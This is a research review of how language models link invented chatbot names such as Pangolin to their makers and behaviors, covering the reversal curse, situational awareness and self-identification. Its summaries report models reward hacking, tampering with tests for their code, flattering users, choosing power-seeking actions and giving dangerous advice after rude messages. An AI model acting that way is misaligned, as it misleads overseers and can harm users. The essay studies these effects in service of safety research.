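Suppose some documents link Pangolin to its maker, Latent AI, and others link it to its behavior, answering in German. Either kind can put the name Pangolin first or last. "For answers in German, ask Pangolin" puts it last. A tester can ask how Pangolin would answer a question about the weather, ask how Latent AI's assistant would answer it, or ask the model about the weather directly. The table lists the links the model needs in each case to reply in German. A link runs forward if the document states it in the order the model has to use it.

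| Order in the training documents | Prompt names Pangolin | Prompt names only Latent AI | Prompt names neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent AI before Pangolin; Pangolin before German | Name to behavior: forward | Company to name: forward. Name to behavior: forward. Across two documents | Self to name: in no document. Name to behavior: forward |
| Pangolin before Latent AI; Pangolin before German | Name to behavior: forward | Company to name: reverse. Name to behavior: forward. Across two documents | Self to name: in no document. Name to behavior: forward |
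| Latent AI before Pangolin; German before Pangolin | Name to behavior: reverse | Company to name: forward. Name to behavior: reverse. Across two documents | Self to name: in no document. Name to behavior: reverse |
| Pangolin before Latent AI; German before Pangolin | Name to behavior: reverse | Company to name: reverse. Name to behavior: reverse. Across two documents | Self to name: in no document. Name to behavior: reverse |

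Prompts that name only Latent AI are hard in every row, because models usually fail to combine two facts that are both new to them. A low score on such a prompt is therefore not evidence of a reversal problem. A researcher would have to compare the top two rows to isolate the effect of order, since those rows differ only in how the documents state the company link.

A model trained on documents that put the behavior before the name should have trouble producing that behavior even when the prompt gives the name, just as Llama-1 models rarely followed instructions that put the answer before the question.

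When the prompt names neither Pangolin nor Latent AI, reordering the documents cannot help the model with the first step, identifying itself as Pangolin, because no document contains that fact. A model that can name its maker but not itself needs even more steps. It must connect itself to Latent AI, Latent AI to Pangolin, and Pangolin to German.

### Seven fictitious chatbots

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots, each with its own task, and fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama-1 models on documents that described the tasks but gave no examples. They then tested each model with prompts that identified a chatbot either by name or by an alias, such as its maker. They asked up to 100 questions per chatbot and averaged the accuracy over the seven.

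In the first experiment, the training set contained one sentence about each chatbot, repeated 300 times, and the prompt gave the chatbot's name. The largest GPT-3 scored at most 6 percent, compared with 2 percent before fine-tuning. The researchers attributed the difference to noise in the automatic scoring of one task. Reversal cannot explain the failure for Pangolin, because the sentence about it ("The Pangolin AI replies in German") puts the name first.

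The researchers then had ChatGPT write 300 paraphrases of each description, and accuracy rose to 17 percent. In a separate comparison that kept the number of documents fixed, paraphrasing a tenth of them was enough to get above the baseline. One paraphrase reads "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", so the paraphrases changed the order of the facts as well as the wording, and the paper doesn't separate the two effects.

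Worked examples helped further. The researchers added three more chatbots, described them in the same way, and included 50 demonstrations of each one doing its task, such as answering in French. These chatbots were not part of the test. Their purpose was to teach the model that a description predicts how a chatbot behaves. With both paraphrases and demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 averaged 37 percent, but demonstrations without paraphrases left it at the baseline. The average hides large differences between tasks:

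| Chatbot | Task | Accuracy of the largest GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Say "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | 100% |
| Raccoon | Give the opposite of an adjective | 70% |
| Aardvark | Give a country's calling code | 60% |
| Kakapo | Pick out the name in a text | 10% |
| Narwhal | Say whether a text is positive or negative | 10% |
| Pangolin | Answer in German | 0% |
| Albatross | Answer incorrectly | 0% |

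Quokka's task only requires the model to repeat a phrase from the descriptions, and it contributes 14 of the 37 points. Narwhal's answers can only be "positive" or "negative", so a model that guessed between them would be right about half the time. A score of 10 percent means that the model usually wasn't doing the task. The average also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, ranging from 5 to 42 percent over seven prompts.

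Unlike accuracy on reversed facts, these scores rose with size, from 10 percent for the smallest GPT-3 model to 14, 29 and 37 percent for successively larger ones. Part of the gain is unrelated to stored facts, because the smaller models also did worse when the prompt contained the description.

The researchers also mixed in ordinary web text to make the training more like pretraining. Accuracy fell only modestly, even when web text made up 80 percent of the training data.

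### Reciting a description and acting on it

The researchers also asked the models to state what each chatbot does, using 50 prompts left out of training. With enough training data, even the smallest models did this about as well as the largest. They could state that Pangolin answers in German, for example, but the smallest GPT-3 model carried out the seven tasks only 10 percent of the time.

To get from name to behavior in the table, the model has to recall the description and then do what it describes. A model can know the description and still give an ordinary English answer, even though the task requires no reversal.

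Recalling a description is also harder when sources disagree, as they often do about real AI systems. In another experiment, two invented news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots. For 40 of these, the training data showed which description was right. When one outlet was right for three quarters of the 40, GPT-3 gave that outlet's description for 92 percent of the other 20. Here GPT-3 only had to state each chatbot's task, and early attempts to make models act on the more reliable description were inconclusive.

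### When the prompt gives only an alias

For the two-document test, the researchers gave each chatbot two aliases. Pangolin's were Latent's assistant and "the AI assistant with a 64k context window" (one that can process about 64,000 tokens at once). For each chatbot, they added 200 documents that linked its name to its aliases but never mentioned its task.

The best result was 9 percent, from the 13-billion-parameter Llama-1. A model that played one of the seven chatbots perfectly and failed at the other six would have scored 14 percent. Results again depended on the prompt. With one wording, GPT-3 models answered most of Pangolin's questions in German but did almost nothing else correctly. The researchers argue that the models must have combined the two documents to do this, which is reasonable provided the models did not also answer in German when the prompt described another assistant.

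The experiment does not support blaming the low scores on the reversal curse. The researchers never varied the order of name and alias. Of the two linking documents they print, one mentions the context window before Pangolin and Latent after it, while the other puts both aliases before the name. If the other linking documents were similar, the models got plenty of practice going from alias to name. The need to combine two documents could have produced the same scores without any reversal.

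A better test would train one model on alias-first documents only and another on name-first documents only, then ask each for the name of Latent AI's assistant. If only the first model could give the name, the cause would be the order of the alias and name in the documents. If both gave the name but neither answered in German, the models would be failing to combine the facts or act on them.

The demonstrations included written reasoning from alias to name to task, but prompts that encouraged the models to reason this way had no significant advantage. Written steps helped much more in later two-hop experiments. The models in this experiment were much older, which may explain the difference.

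### How reward can strengthen a weak link

A score near zero does not mean that the description had no effect. *Taken out of context* shows this with reinforcement learning, which makes an output more likely when it earns a high numerical reward. The researchers took the 7-billion-parameter Llama-1, fine-tuned it on the chatbot documents, and had it write one-sentence film reviews as Pangolin. The reward for a review y was

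R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 × german(y)

where sentiment(y) is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how positive the review is, and german(y) is 1 if the review is in German and 0 otherwise. The prompt was in English and did not mention German.

A control model, trained without the documents about Pangolin, never received the larger reward. It learned to write glowing reviews in English, and its reward leveled off at 0.94. The model trained on the documents wrote 88 percent of its reviews in German after 500 training steps, and its average reward reached 9.16. At first it only needed to answer in German occasionally, because the reward for those answers made German more likely.

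The prompts named Pangolin throughout, so the model didn't have to infer its identity. When asked to respond as another chatbot, it also used German more than before, but the increase was at most a tenth of the increase for Pangolin.

### Knowing that a description is about oneself

The prompts in most of these tests describe Pangolin in the third person. The standard one states that Pangolin "is given the input", followed by a question, and the model continues the text. A model could answer correctly without taking itself to be Pangolin, by predicting how someone else's chatbot would respond.

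Self-locating knowledge is a model's knowledge that a description it has learned is about itself. Berglund and colleagues explain it with a story in which Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads a newspaper article about the actor Brad Pitt. He now knows several facts about Brad Pitt, but not that they are about him. If the article mentions that Brad Pitt needs daily medication for a serious illness, he won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt.

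The researchers make this kind of knowledge one of three conditions for situational awareness. A model M must know in technical detail how developers build and test models like it. It must be able to recognize which stage of that process it is in, such as a test or deployment. And this knowledge must be self-locating. A formal version of the last condition is

if M knows that argmax_y R_M(y | x) = ŷ, then M(x) = ŷ

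Here R_M(y | x) is the reward M gets for output y on input x, and ŷ is the output with the highest reward. M "knows" a statement if it answers yes when asked whether the statement is true, however the question is worded. Put simply, if M affirms that an answer is the best one for it to give, it gives that answer.

The researchers do not claim that this is an especially good definition, and their experiments show a difficulty with it. A model can fail the condition because it does not realize that the facts apply to it, or because it cannot turn a description into behavior, as happened with Pangolin even when the prompt gave the name. The amnesiac has only the first problem, since he would know what to do with the medicine.

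An appendix to the paper speculates about whether a model could learn that it is a particular model just by predicting text. Suppose a model's training data includes a paper stating that the data contains no two documents with the same 2,000 tokens in a row. If the model then meets a document whose first 1,999 tokens match an earlier one, it could infer that the next token must differ from the one in the earlier document. To use the rule, it would have to treat that paper as a description of its own training data. The researchers concede that a model might instead learn such patterns from examples, without needing to know anything about itself.

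### Giving the model a name

A developer can supply the missing link with a system prompt, which is text placed before the user's first message. If the system prompt begins "You are Pangolin", the name is in the model's context, so the model doesn't have to recall who it is. It still has to recall what Pangolin does and act on it, as with any prompt that names Pangolin.

Training can also give a model an identity. Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, often rewards the model for accurate statements about itself. A model that learns to answer "Who are you?" with "I am Pangolin" has practiced the forward direction, from itself to the name.

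But a user who asks about the weather does not ask for the model's name. To use what it has read about Pangolin, the model would have to answer a two-hop question internally, first retrieving its name and then looking up the behavior. If training has taught it the name only as a word to output, as happened with new facts in Shi's experiments, it might correctly introduce itself as Pangolin and still not apply what it has read. This is a prediction from the two-hop experiments, not a direct measurement. A model that thinks before answering could avoid the problem by writing down its name first.

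*Social Priors* (2026) cites the Persona Selection Model, a proposal that post-training selects among characters a model learned in pretraining. If that is right, training a model to behave like a certain assistant could bring out other traits of the same character, even without any sentence that tells the model its name.

The closest test that uses a real assistant's name comes from Anthropic. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues continued training several pretrained models on documents about Claude, Anthropic's assistant. One set of documents described a Claude that often reward hacks, which means getting a high score by violating the intent of a task. The other set described a Claude that never does. Neither set contained examples of the behavior.

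The researchers then gave the models requests that tempted them to cheat, together with a few examples of honest responses. In the largest model, reward hacking rose from 4.7 to 9.1 percent after the documents about a cheating Claude and fell to 3.5 percent after those about an honest one. In Haiku, a smaller Claude model, it rose from 4.1 to 7.2 percent and fell to 2.9 percent, respectively. Size did not have a consistent effect, since the documents about a cheating Claude did not increase reward hacking in the second-largest model in the series. However, the larger the model, the more often it began to write about maximizing its reward in its reasoning.

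The documents linked the name Claude to a behavior, but it is less clear what linked the models to that name. The shortened examples that the researchers print label the speakers only as a human and an assistant. The models may have identified the assistant as Claude, or they may have learned from the documents that AI assistants in general behave this way. Training a model on the same documents, with Claude's name replaced by that of a clearly different assistant, could distinguish between these explanations.

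The models could also write in a scratchpad before answering, so they could recall the documents explicitly. When they had to answer political questions without the scratchpad, the documents still had some effect on how often they flattered the user's views. This effect appeared after two kinds of reinforcement learning, but not after supervised training on example conversations.

More realistic post-training removed most of the worst effects. Models stopped, or almost stopped, tampering with the tests for their code, and deceptive behavior returned to normal except for a slight increase under one method. The researchers describe the work as preliminary. Their training sets were large, at 92 million and 150 million tokens, so a few passing remarks about Claude on the web would presumably have a much smaller effect.

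### Text about AI systems in general

Much of what people write about AI concerns AI systems in general. A model can apply a statement such as "AI assistants resist being shut down" to itself without access to its own name, as long as something identifies it as an AI assistant.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. Some models also received synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and behaved either well or badly. Other models received such documents only in a short final stage of pretraining. The test questions offered a choice between a safe action and a harmful one that would help an AI keep or gain power. In tests before post-training, every prompt identified the model as an AI.

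The table shows how often models chose the harmful action, in percent. Guessing would give 50.

| Text about AI in the training data | Before post-training | After, no system prompt | After, told "You are an AI assistant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Most text about AI removed | 30.9 | 30.8 | 31.4 |
| AIs behaving badly, added throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 | 26.8 |
| AIs behaving badly, added at the end | 73.5 | 45.7 | 47.5 |
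| AIs behaving well, added throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 | 12.4 |
| AIs behaving well, added at the end | 0.9 | 15.2 | 14.4 |

The documents about well-behaved AIs had a large effect that persisted through post-training. The effect extended to a separate set of questions with no matching documents, where harmful choices, measured before post-training, fell from 40 to 6 percent.

The evidence on bad behavior is more mixed. With such documents added throughout training, the model chose the harmful action 50.8 percent of the time, which could mean that it had no preference. After post-training, it also made fewer harmful choices than the model trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to target. The model trained on the documents at the end provides better evidence, because it chose the harmful action 73.5 percent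 of the time, well above chance, and much of the effect survived post-training.

In this study, the documents connected "AI" to a behavior and the prompt connected the model to "AI", so the model did not need a name or a link between two documents. After post-training, the models behaved much the same with or without a system prompt that called them AI assistants, at least when their training had included the added documents. They may have learned in post-training that they were assistants, but they could also have inferred from the questions that they were AIs. One question asks the model how it would design "your successor model", which makes little sense unless the reader is an AI. Questions that apply equally to people and machines would show whether the models connect themselves to "AI" without such a cue.

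The researchers also trained a model on 28,872 stories about an admirable character whose name was a token with no ordinary meaning, then told the model that it was this character. This resembles the Pangolin case, except that the prompt supplied the first link. The model made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary web text. The comparison does not show how much the stories contributed, because the training data also left out most text about AI, which on its own reduced harmful choices from 44.7 to 30.9 percent. The researchers call the result only "some evidence" and found that the stories worked far less well than the documents about AI.

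An assistant may pick up behavior even from characters that aren't AIs. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models to write stories about characters with odd habits, such as talking about bees, and checked whether the assistant showed the same habits in unrelated conversations. In one case, the characters were helpful until someone insulted them, then became harmful. The assistant trained on these stories gave sensible advice about a tripping circuit breaker, but after a rude message it recommended bypassing the breaker. According to the paper, assistants absorb traits from characters they resemble, so a character can influence an assistant without sharing its name. However, the model wrote these stories in its role as the assistant, so it had practiced producing the behavior as well as reading about it.

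### Descriptions against examples

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied how strongly a description influences models of up to 110 billion parameters when later training favors different behavior. Midtraining here means further training on documents between pretraining and post-training. The documents described dispatchers who choose crews for trading ships. In one version the dispatchers follow a charter of seven rules, and in the other they maximize profit.

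The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 dispatching decisions that were correct under both motives, and tested them on decisions where the motives conflicted. The prompts put the model in the dispatcher's role, which it could use to connect itself to the documents. The descriptions determined how the largest model interpreted the ambiguous examples. It followed the charter 90 percent of the time after reading about charter-following dispatchers, and chose profit 92 percent of the time after reading about profit-seeking ones.

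When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 decisions (2 percent) with ones that clearly favored profit, the share of the model's choices that followed the charter fell from 90 to 13 percent. The model still described the charter accurately in conversation and endorsed it as often as before.

Models also followed rules less reliably when the fine-tuning data had no examples of them. Five of the seven charter rules appeared in the fine-tuning decisions, and the models learned these fully with or without the documents. For the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19 to 53 percent in the largest model and from 26 to 37 percent in one with 27 billion parameters. These documents included examples of models following the two rules, and the gains shrank in both models when the researchers replaced the examples with general descriptions of the same length.

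Midtraining had no effect on the behavior of a 4-billion-parameter model at any dose the researchers tried, so size seems to matter at the lower end. But a larger model that can reason before it answers does not necessarily act on what it has read. In one experiment, a 26-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning often reasoned about the charter, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in the midtraining documents, and still chose the most profitable crew.

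## From a model's behavior back to a name or description

A model that answers in German, or that a developer has trained to do so, might have to infer from this behavior that it is Pangolin. The sentence "Pangolin answers in German" doesn't train the model to predict the name from the behavior, because the name comes first. If the model has read only descriptions in this order, the reversal curse implies that it will fail to answer "Which assistant answers in German?", as models did when Berglund and colleagues asked them such questions about invented celebrities.

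A model could also arrive at the name without recalling which character has the behavior. Training on a behavior can change the character a model plays, including traits that the training data never showed. If the model comes to play Pangolin, it may say "I am Pangolin" when a user asks who it is. The reversal curse applies directly only to recall, not to this change of character.

### How training on a behavior could select a name

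Suppose a model treats its own replies as evidence about which assistant it is. After one reply in German, Bayes' rule gives

P(Pangolin | German) / P(ordinary | German) = [P(German | Pangolin) / P(German | ordinary)] × [P(Pangolin) / P(ordinary)]

where "ordinary" stands for an assistant with no special habits. Say the odds of being Pangolin start at 1 to 999, Pangolin always answers in German, and an ordinary assistant does so for one English question in a thousand. A single German reply then makes the odds about even, and a second raises them to about 1,000 to 1. The right-hand side needs only the probability of German given each assistant, which is the direction that name-first descriptions teach. The model does have to consider Pangolin as a candidate in the first place, though.

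Gradient descent could have a similar effect without any explicit calculation. If an internal state that represents Pangolin makes German more likely, training on German replies should strengthen that state. But this training can also raise the probability of German words directly, and it never trains the model to produce the name.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a similar disagreement about emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general. One account is that the model infers what kind of author would produce such data and behaves like that author in every context. The other is that training changes whatever internal directions help with the narrow task, and some of these also affect other behavior. The broad misalignment largely disappears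 if the training data present the same insecure code as material for a security course, which favors the first account because only the apparent intention differs. The study also found that four unrelated domains of bad behavior share one set of internal directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and that these directions exist before the fine-tuning. This evidence comes from one model, but it suggests that such training draws on a character the model already has. A model may have no such existing directions for Pangolin, which it knows only from a few hundred recent sentences.

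Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how far a persona spreads beyond the domain of its training. They found that models roughly follow

Φ⁻¹(rate outside the domain) ≈ a + b × Φ⁻¹(rate inside the domain)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, and a and b are constants. Much the same line fits Qwen and Llama models of different sizes, so a larger model does not seem to spread a persona further once it has learned the behavior equally well. Training only the later layers kept unsafe behavior more within its domain. These are rates of behavior, however, and a model could take on all of a character's habits without ever giving its name.

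### Describing a trained behavior

To recall the name, a model would first have to recognize its own behavior. Betley and colleagues tested this in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned models on choices that followed a pattern, such as always taking the riskier of two options, with no text describing the pattern. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), the models could in some circumstances report the behavior, with answers such as "I am risky".

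Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, reran three of these settings with open models. In the third, the model learns to steer a conversation so that the other person says a certain word that the model itself never uses. The ranges cover two ways of fine-tuning, one of which changed very few weights.

| Trained behavior | Model | Answers that described the behavior |
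|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | Gemma-2-9B | 100% |
| Insecure code | Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B | 82–85% |
| Getting someone to say "ring" | Gemma-2-27B | 66–72% |
| Getting someone to say "spring" | Gemma-2-27B | 56–68% |

Some of the questions offer only two options, such as secure or insecure code, so a model could get half of those right by guessing. The tables also don't include the models' scores before fine-tuning. For comparison, the researchers took the internal change produced by one kind of training and applied it to questions about the other. Only 10 to 22 percent of answers then described the behavior being asked about, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the high scores.

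Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced nearly the whole effect by adding one fixed vector to the model's activity. A vector that pushes a model toward risk can make both a risky choice and the word "risk" more probable without the model retrieving any stored statement about itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the stronger claim that such reports require privileged access to the model's own internals. It cites a study by Plunkett and colleagues that is harder to explain by a general push of this kind. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different attributes, and the models could then report those weights accurately without seeing their own choices.

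A model's description of itself can also change when its behavior changes. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models to become emergently misaligned and then fine-tuned them again to realign them. The misaligned models rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original and realigned models rated themselves.

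These results are consistent with the reversal curse. Pretraining has linked the ordinary words "risk" and "insecure" to examples in every order, but the only links to "Pangolin" come from the descriptions. A model that can output "I answer in German" must still retrieve the name "Pangolin" from "German".

The reversal curse should also make it hard for a model to say what triggers its behavior. *Story Imprinting* describes a GPT-4.1 model fine-tuned on 6,000 stories, only 100 of which showed a character turning harmful after an insult. The model turned harmful in 16 percent of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. Since the insult always came before the harmful advice in the stories, asking the model what makes it give such advice is a reverse question. Training on text that puts the behavior before its trigger should help, as reversing the order does with other facts.

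### Whether these descriptions are about the model

Models are much worse at describing their own behavior when they haven't been trained to have one conspicuous habit. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often models showed particular behaviors in nine evaluations and asked the models to predict those rates. In the sycophancy test, for example, models predicted how often they would abandon a correct answer under pushback in each of several academic subjects. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual rates, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

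The models' predictions about themselves had a mean correlation of 0.04 when they were given a general description of the situation, and 0.24 when they were given the exact questions. But the same models' predictions about "capable AI agents in general" scored 0.28, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves scored 0.35. The average of other models' actual behavior scored 0.53.

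A low score would mean little if all models behaved alike, because there would be nothing specific to know. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the reliable variation in each evaluation belongs to the individual model:

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between a model's rates and the average of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The share was largest in a test of demographic bias and two tests of agents that must follow a policy. Direct self-reports failed on these three tests, where there was the most to know, scoring only −0.11, 0.01 and 0.08.

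Size made no detectable difference to how well models predicted the ways they differ from other AI assistants. The study included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which were better only at predicting how AI assistants behave in general. The one consistent effect of asking about "you" instead of a generic agent was to lower the stated rates of harmful behavior by 15 points.

These findings are compatible with the success of fine-tuned models. A model trained always to take risks has one strong trait and is tested on it, while Blandfort and Pawar ask how a model's ordinary behavior varies between situations. Answering in German is a similarly strong trait. It would be much harder for a model to recognize itself in a description of an assistant whose habits differ only slightly from those of its competitors.

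### Naming a chatbot from its replies

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) came closest to testing whether a model can infer from replies in German that the chatbot is Pangolin. The researchers reused Pangolin and Albatross and added a third chatbot, Axolotl. In their version, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each chatbot, with no examples of its behavior.

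In the first experiment, the prompt contained a conversation in which the assistant had behaved like one of the chatbots. The researchers asked the model what its name was and how it behaved. After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84 percent of the time. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, and GPT-4o mini identified none of the three.

GPT-4o already called itself Pangolin 49 percent of the time without any examples, although the descriptions were in the third person. Fine-tuning had apparently made the chatbots' names likely answers to any question about a name. The German replies still raised the odds of "Pangolin" from about even to at least 5 to 1. But the model was choosing among a few names it had just learned, which is easier than picking out its own name from those of all the assistants in its training data.

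The result also required no reversal, because the training data included examples that go from behavior to name. One published example asks which chatbot suits users who want German, and the answer is Pangolin. A similar example exists for Axolotl, so the order of name and behavior alone cannot explain why GPT-4o failed to name it. The researchers point out that Axolotl's name is longer in tokens. But GPT-4o also described Axolotl's behavior less often than Pangolin's, and a preference for vowels is harder to notice than a change of language.

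The second experiment tested the persona route. The researchers took the GPT-4o that had been trained on the descriptions and trained it further on seven successive batches of replies, each with more words beginning with vowels than the last. After four batches, it used as many of these words as a model without the descriptions did after seven, so the descriptions had made the behavior easier to learn.

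The researchers then asked the model for its name, with no examples in the prompt. After each of the first five batches of behavior training, it called itself Axolotl more often than it had before the training, but the rate peaked early and had fallen below its starting point by the sixth. From the third batch on, Axolotl was the most frequent of the three names. The model used Albatross less as training went on, which suggests that the training didn't simply favor names that start with a vowel. The researchers suggest that Axolotl's later decline could mean the model was forgetting the descriptions. GPT-4o mini again showed no clear effect.

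Imran and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may infer a description from the replies and then look up the name, or training may have given the name and the description similar internal representations, so that activating one activates the other. In the second explanation the link works in both directions, so training on descriptions that put the name first would be enough for the model to name the chatbot. The experiments on invented celebrities give little support for that. The researchers propose asking the model which chatbot would *not* have written the replies, because similarity alone could not produce the right answer.

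### Famous figures and obscure ones

In other experiments, a model adopts an identity that nobody has named. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, describes how fine-tuning on a few harmless facts about a historical figure can make a model adopt that figure's persona in unrelated conversations, even if no single fact identifies the person. In another paper from 2025, Betley and colleagues studied such effects, and one of their models learned to give nineteenth-century names for birds. According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), that model then acted more generally as if it lived in the nineteenth century.

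This may not be a counterexample to the reversal curse, even though the model infers an identity from traits. Pretraining text about a famous person probably states such facts in both orders, so the model may have learned the links from traits to identity directly. If so, it should do much worse with people who appear in little text.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, provide some evidence for this. They prompted Llama 3.3 70B with first-person biographical questions and answers about a figure, without giving the name. They then asked the model for its name, birthplace, era, occupation and most important person, and a second model judged whether the answers fit the figure. Averaged over 15 personas, Llama took on the identity 0 percent of the time with two facts, 10 percent with six, 25 percent with ten and 50 percent with 32. But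 the more famous figures reached 80 to 100 percent, while the more obscure ones stayed at 0.

The prompt contained the facts, but the model had to use its weights to connect them to the figure, so this is a test of recall from traits to identity. The reversal curse would produce this pattern, but so would Llama having learned less about obscure people. A fair comparison would include only figures whose facts Llama can produce when given the name. Also, five of the 15 personas were types, such as an Athenian chronicler, so they had no individual name to recall.

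A model can give the right name without having taken on the rest of the character. When Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to speak as these figures, it claimed the right identity 98 percent of the time. But when challenged, it stood by the false beliefs of the figure's era in only 14 percent of cases, and tests of its internal activity showed that it still represented most of those beliefs as false. A model that has come to call itself Pangolin could likewise lack most of Pangolin's traits. Conversely, the assistant in *Story Imprinting* could pick up the characters' habits without picking up a name, because the characters had a different name in each story.

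### Models that get their own name wrong

Commercial models sometimes identify themselves as a different model. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) calls this identity confusion and lists several cases. For instance, Google's Gemini-Pro identified itself as Baidu's Wenxin when asked in Chinese, and GPT-4 identified itself as GPT-3 when users accessed it through OpenAI's API.

How a model identifies itself can depend on the interface, which may leave out the system prompt that supplies its name. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested whether models would correct questions that named the wrong model family. The version of GPT-4o available through the programming interface became confused, particularly when asked which version of Claude it was, and Gemini 2.0 Flash had similar trouble. The web versions of the models in the main studies all appear to have system instructions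 that identify the model.

Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, tested 16 newer models with twelve prompts that hide the question of the model's identity in a story, a puzzle or a picture. If a model evaded the question, another model followed up to three times. The share of conversations in which a model directly claimed a false identity ranged from 0 to 82 percent. These rates don't apply to everyday use, since the prompts were designed to mislead, and Krishna and Jain expect models to do adequately when asked directly.

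The error rate can differ widely between versions in the same model family. It fell from 74 percent for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14 percent for Qwen3.6-Plus, and from 61 percent for Kimi-K2.5 to 11 percent for Kimi-K2.6. Krishna and Jain suspect that the developers strengthened the newer models' training on their own identity. GPT-5.4-Nano, one of OpenAI's smaller models, had a rate near zero, so a model does not need to be large to avoid these errors.

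Krishna and Jain connect the errors to distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's output. A persona shift could then explain them. A model that learns to write like a famous assistant might identify itself as that assistant, much as Llama identified itself as a famous person based on biographical facts. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to repeat sentences in which the other assistant gave its name. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by removing every mention of a name or maker from the output before training on it.

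### The missing experiment

None of these studies combines training on a behavior with descriptions in one controlled order. Imran and colleagues used both orders, and Sturgeon and colleagues used figures who were already in the model's pretraining data. In the reinforcement-learning test with film reviews, the prompt already included the name Pangolin.

A suitable experiment would use three copies of a model. Researchers would train one only on name-first descriptions of several invented assistants, another only on behavior-first descriptions, and the third on neither. They would then train all three to answer in German, without mentioning any assistant, and have each answer two questions without chain of thought.

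| Descriptions | "Which assistant answers in German?" | "What is your name?" |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | Reversal curse predicts failure | "Pangolin" would indicate a persona shift |
| Behavior first | Should succeed | "Pangolin" could come from recall or a persona shift |
| None | Cannot know the name | Shows how often the name appears by chance |

The top row matters most. If that copy could not name the assistant that answers in German but gave its own name as Pangolin, training on the behavior would have linked it to the name in a way that avoids the reversal curse. If it failed on both questions while the behavior-first copy succeeded on both, the order of name and behavior in the descriptions would limit self-identification as well as recall. If the behavior-first copy could name the German-speaking assistant but not itself, the obstacle would be identifying itself as that assistant,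 which requires self-locating knowledge.

Because GPT-4o had a 49 percent baseline, the researchers would have to ask for the name both before and after the behavior training. They should also compare the probabilities of all the invented names, and pair the names with different behaviors in repeated runs, so that a name's length or first letter could not decide the result. They would need to test several model sizes to learn whether the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini reflects a trend.
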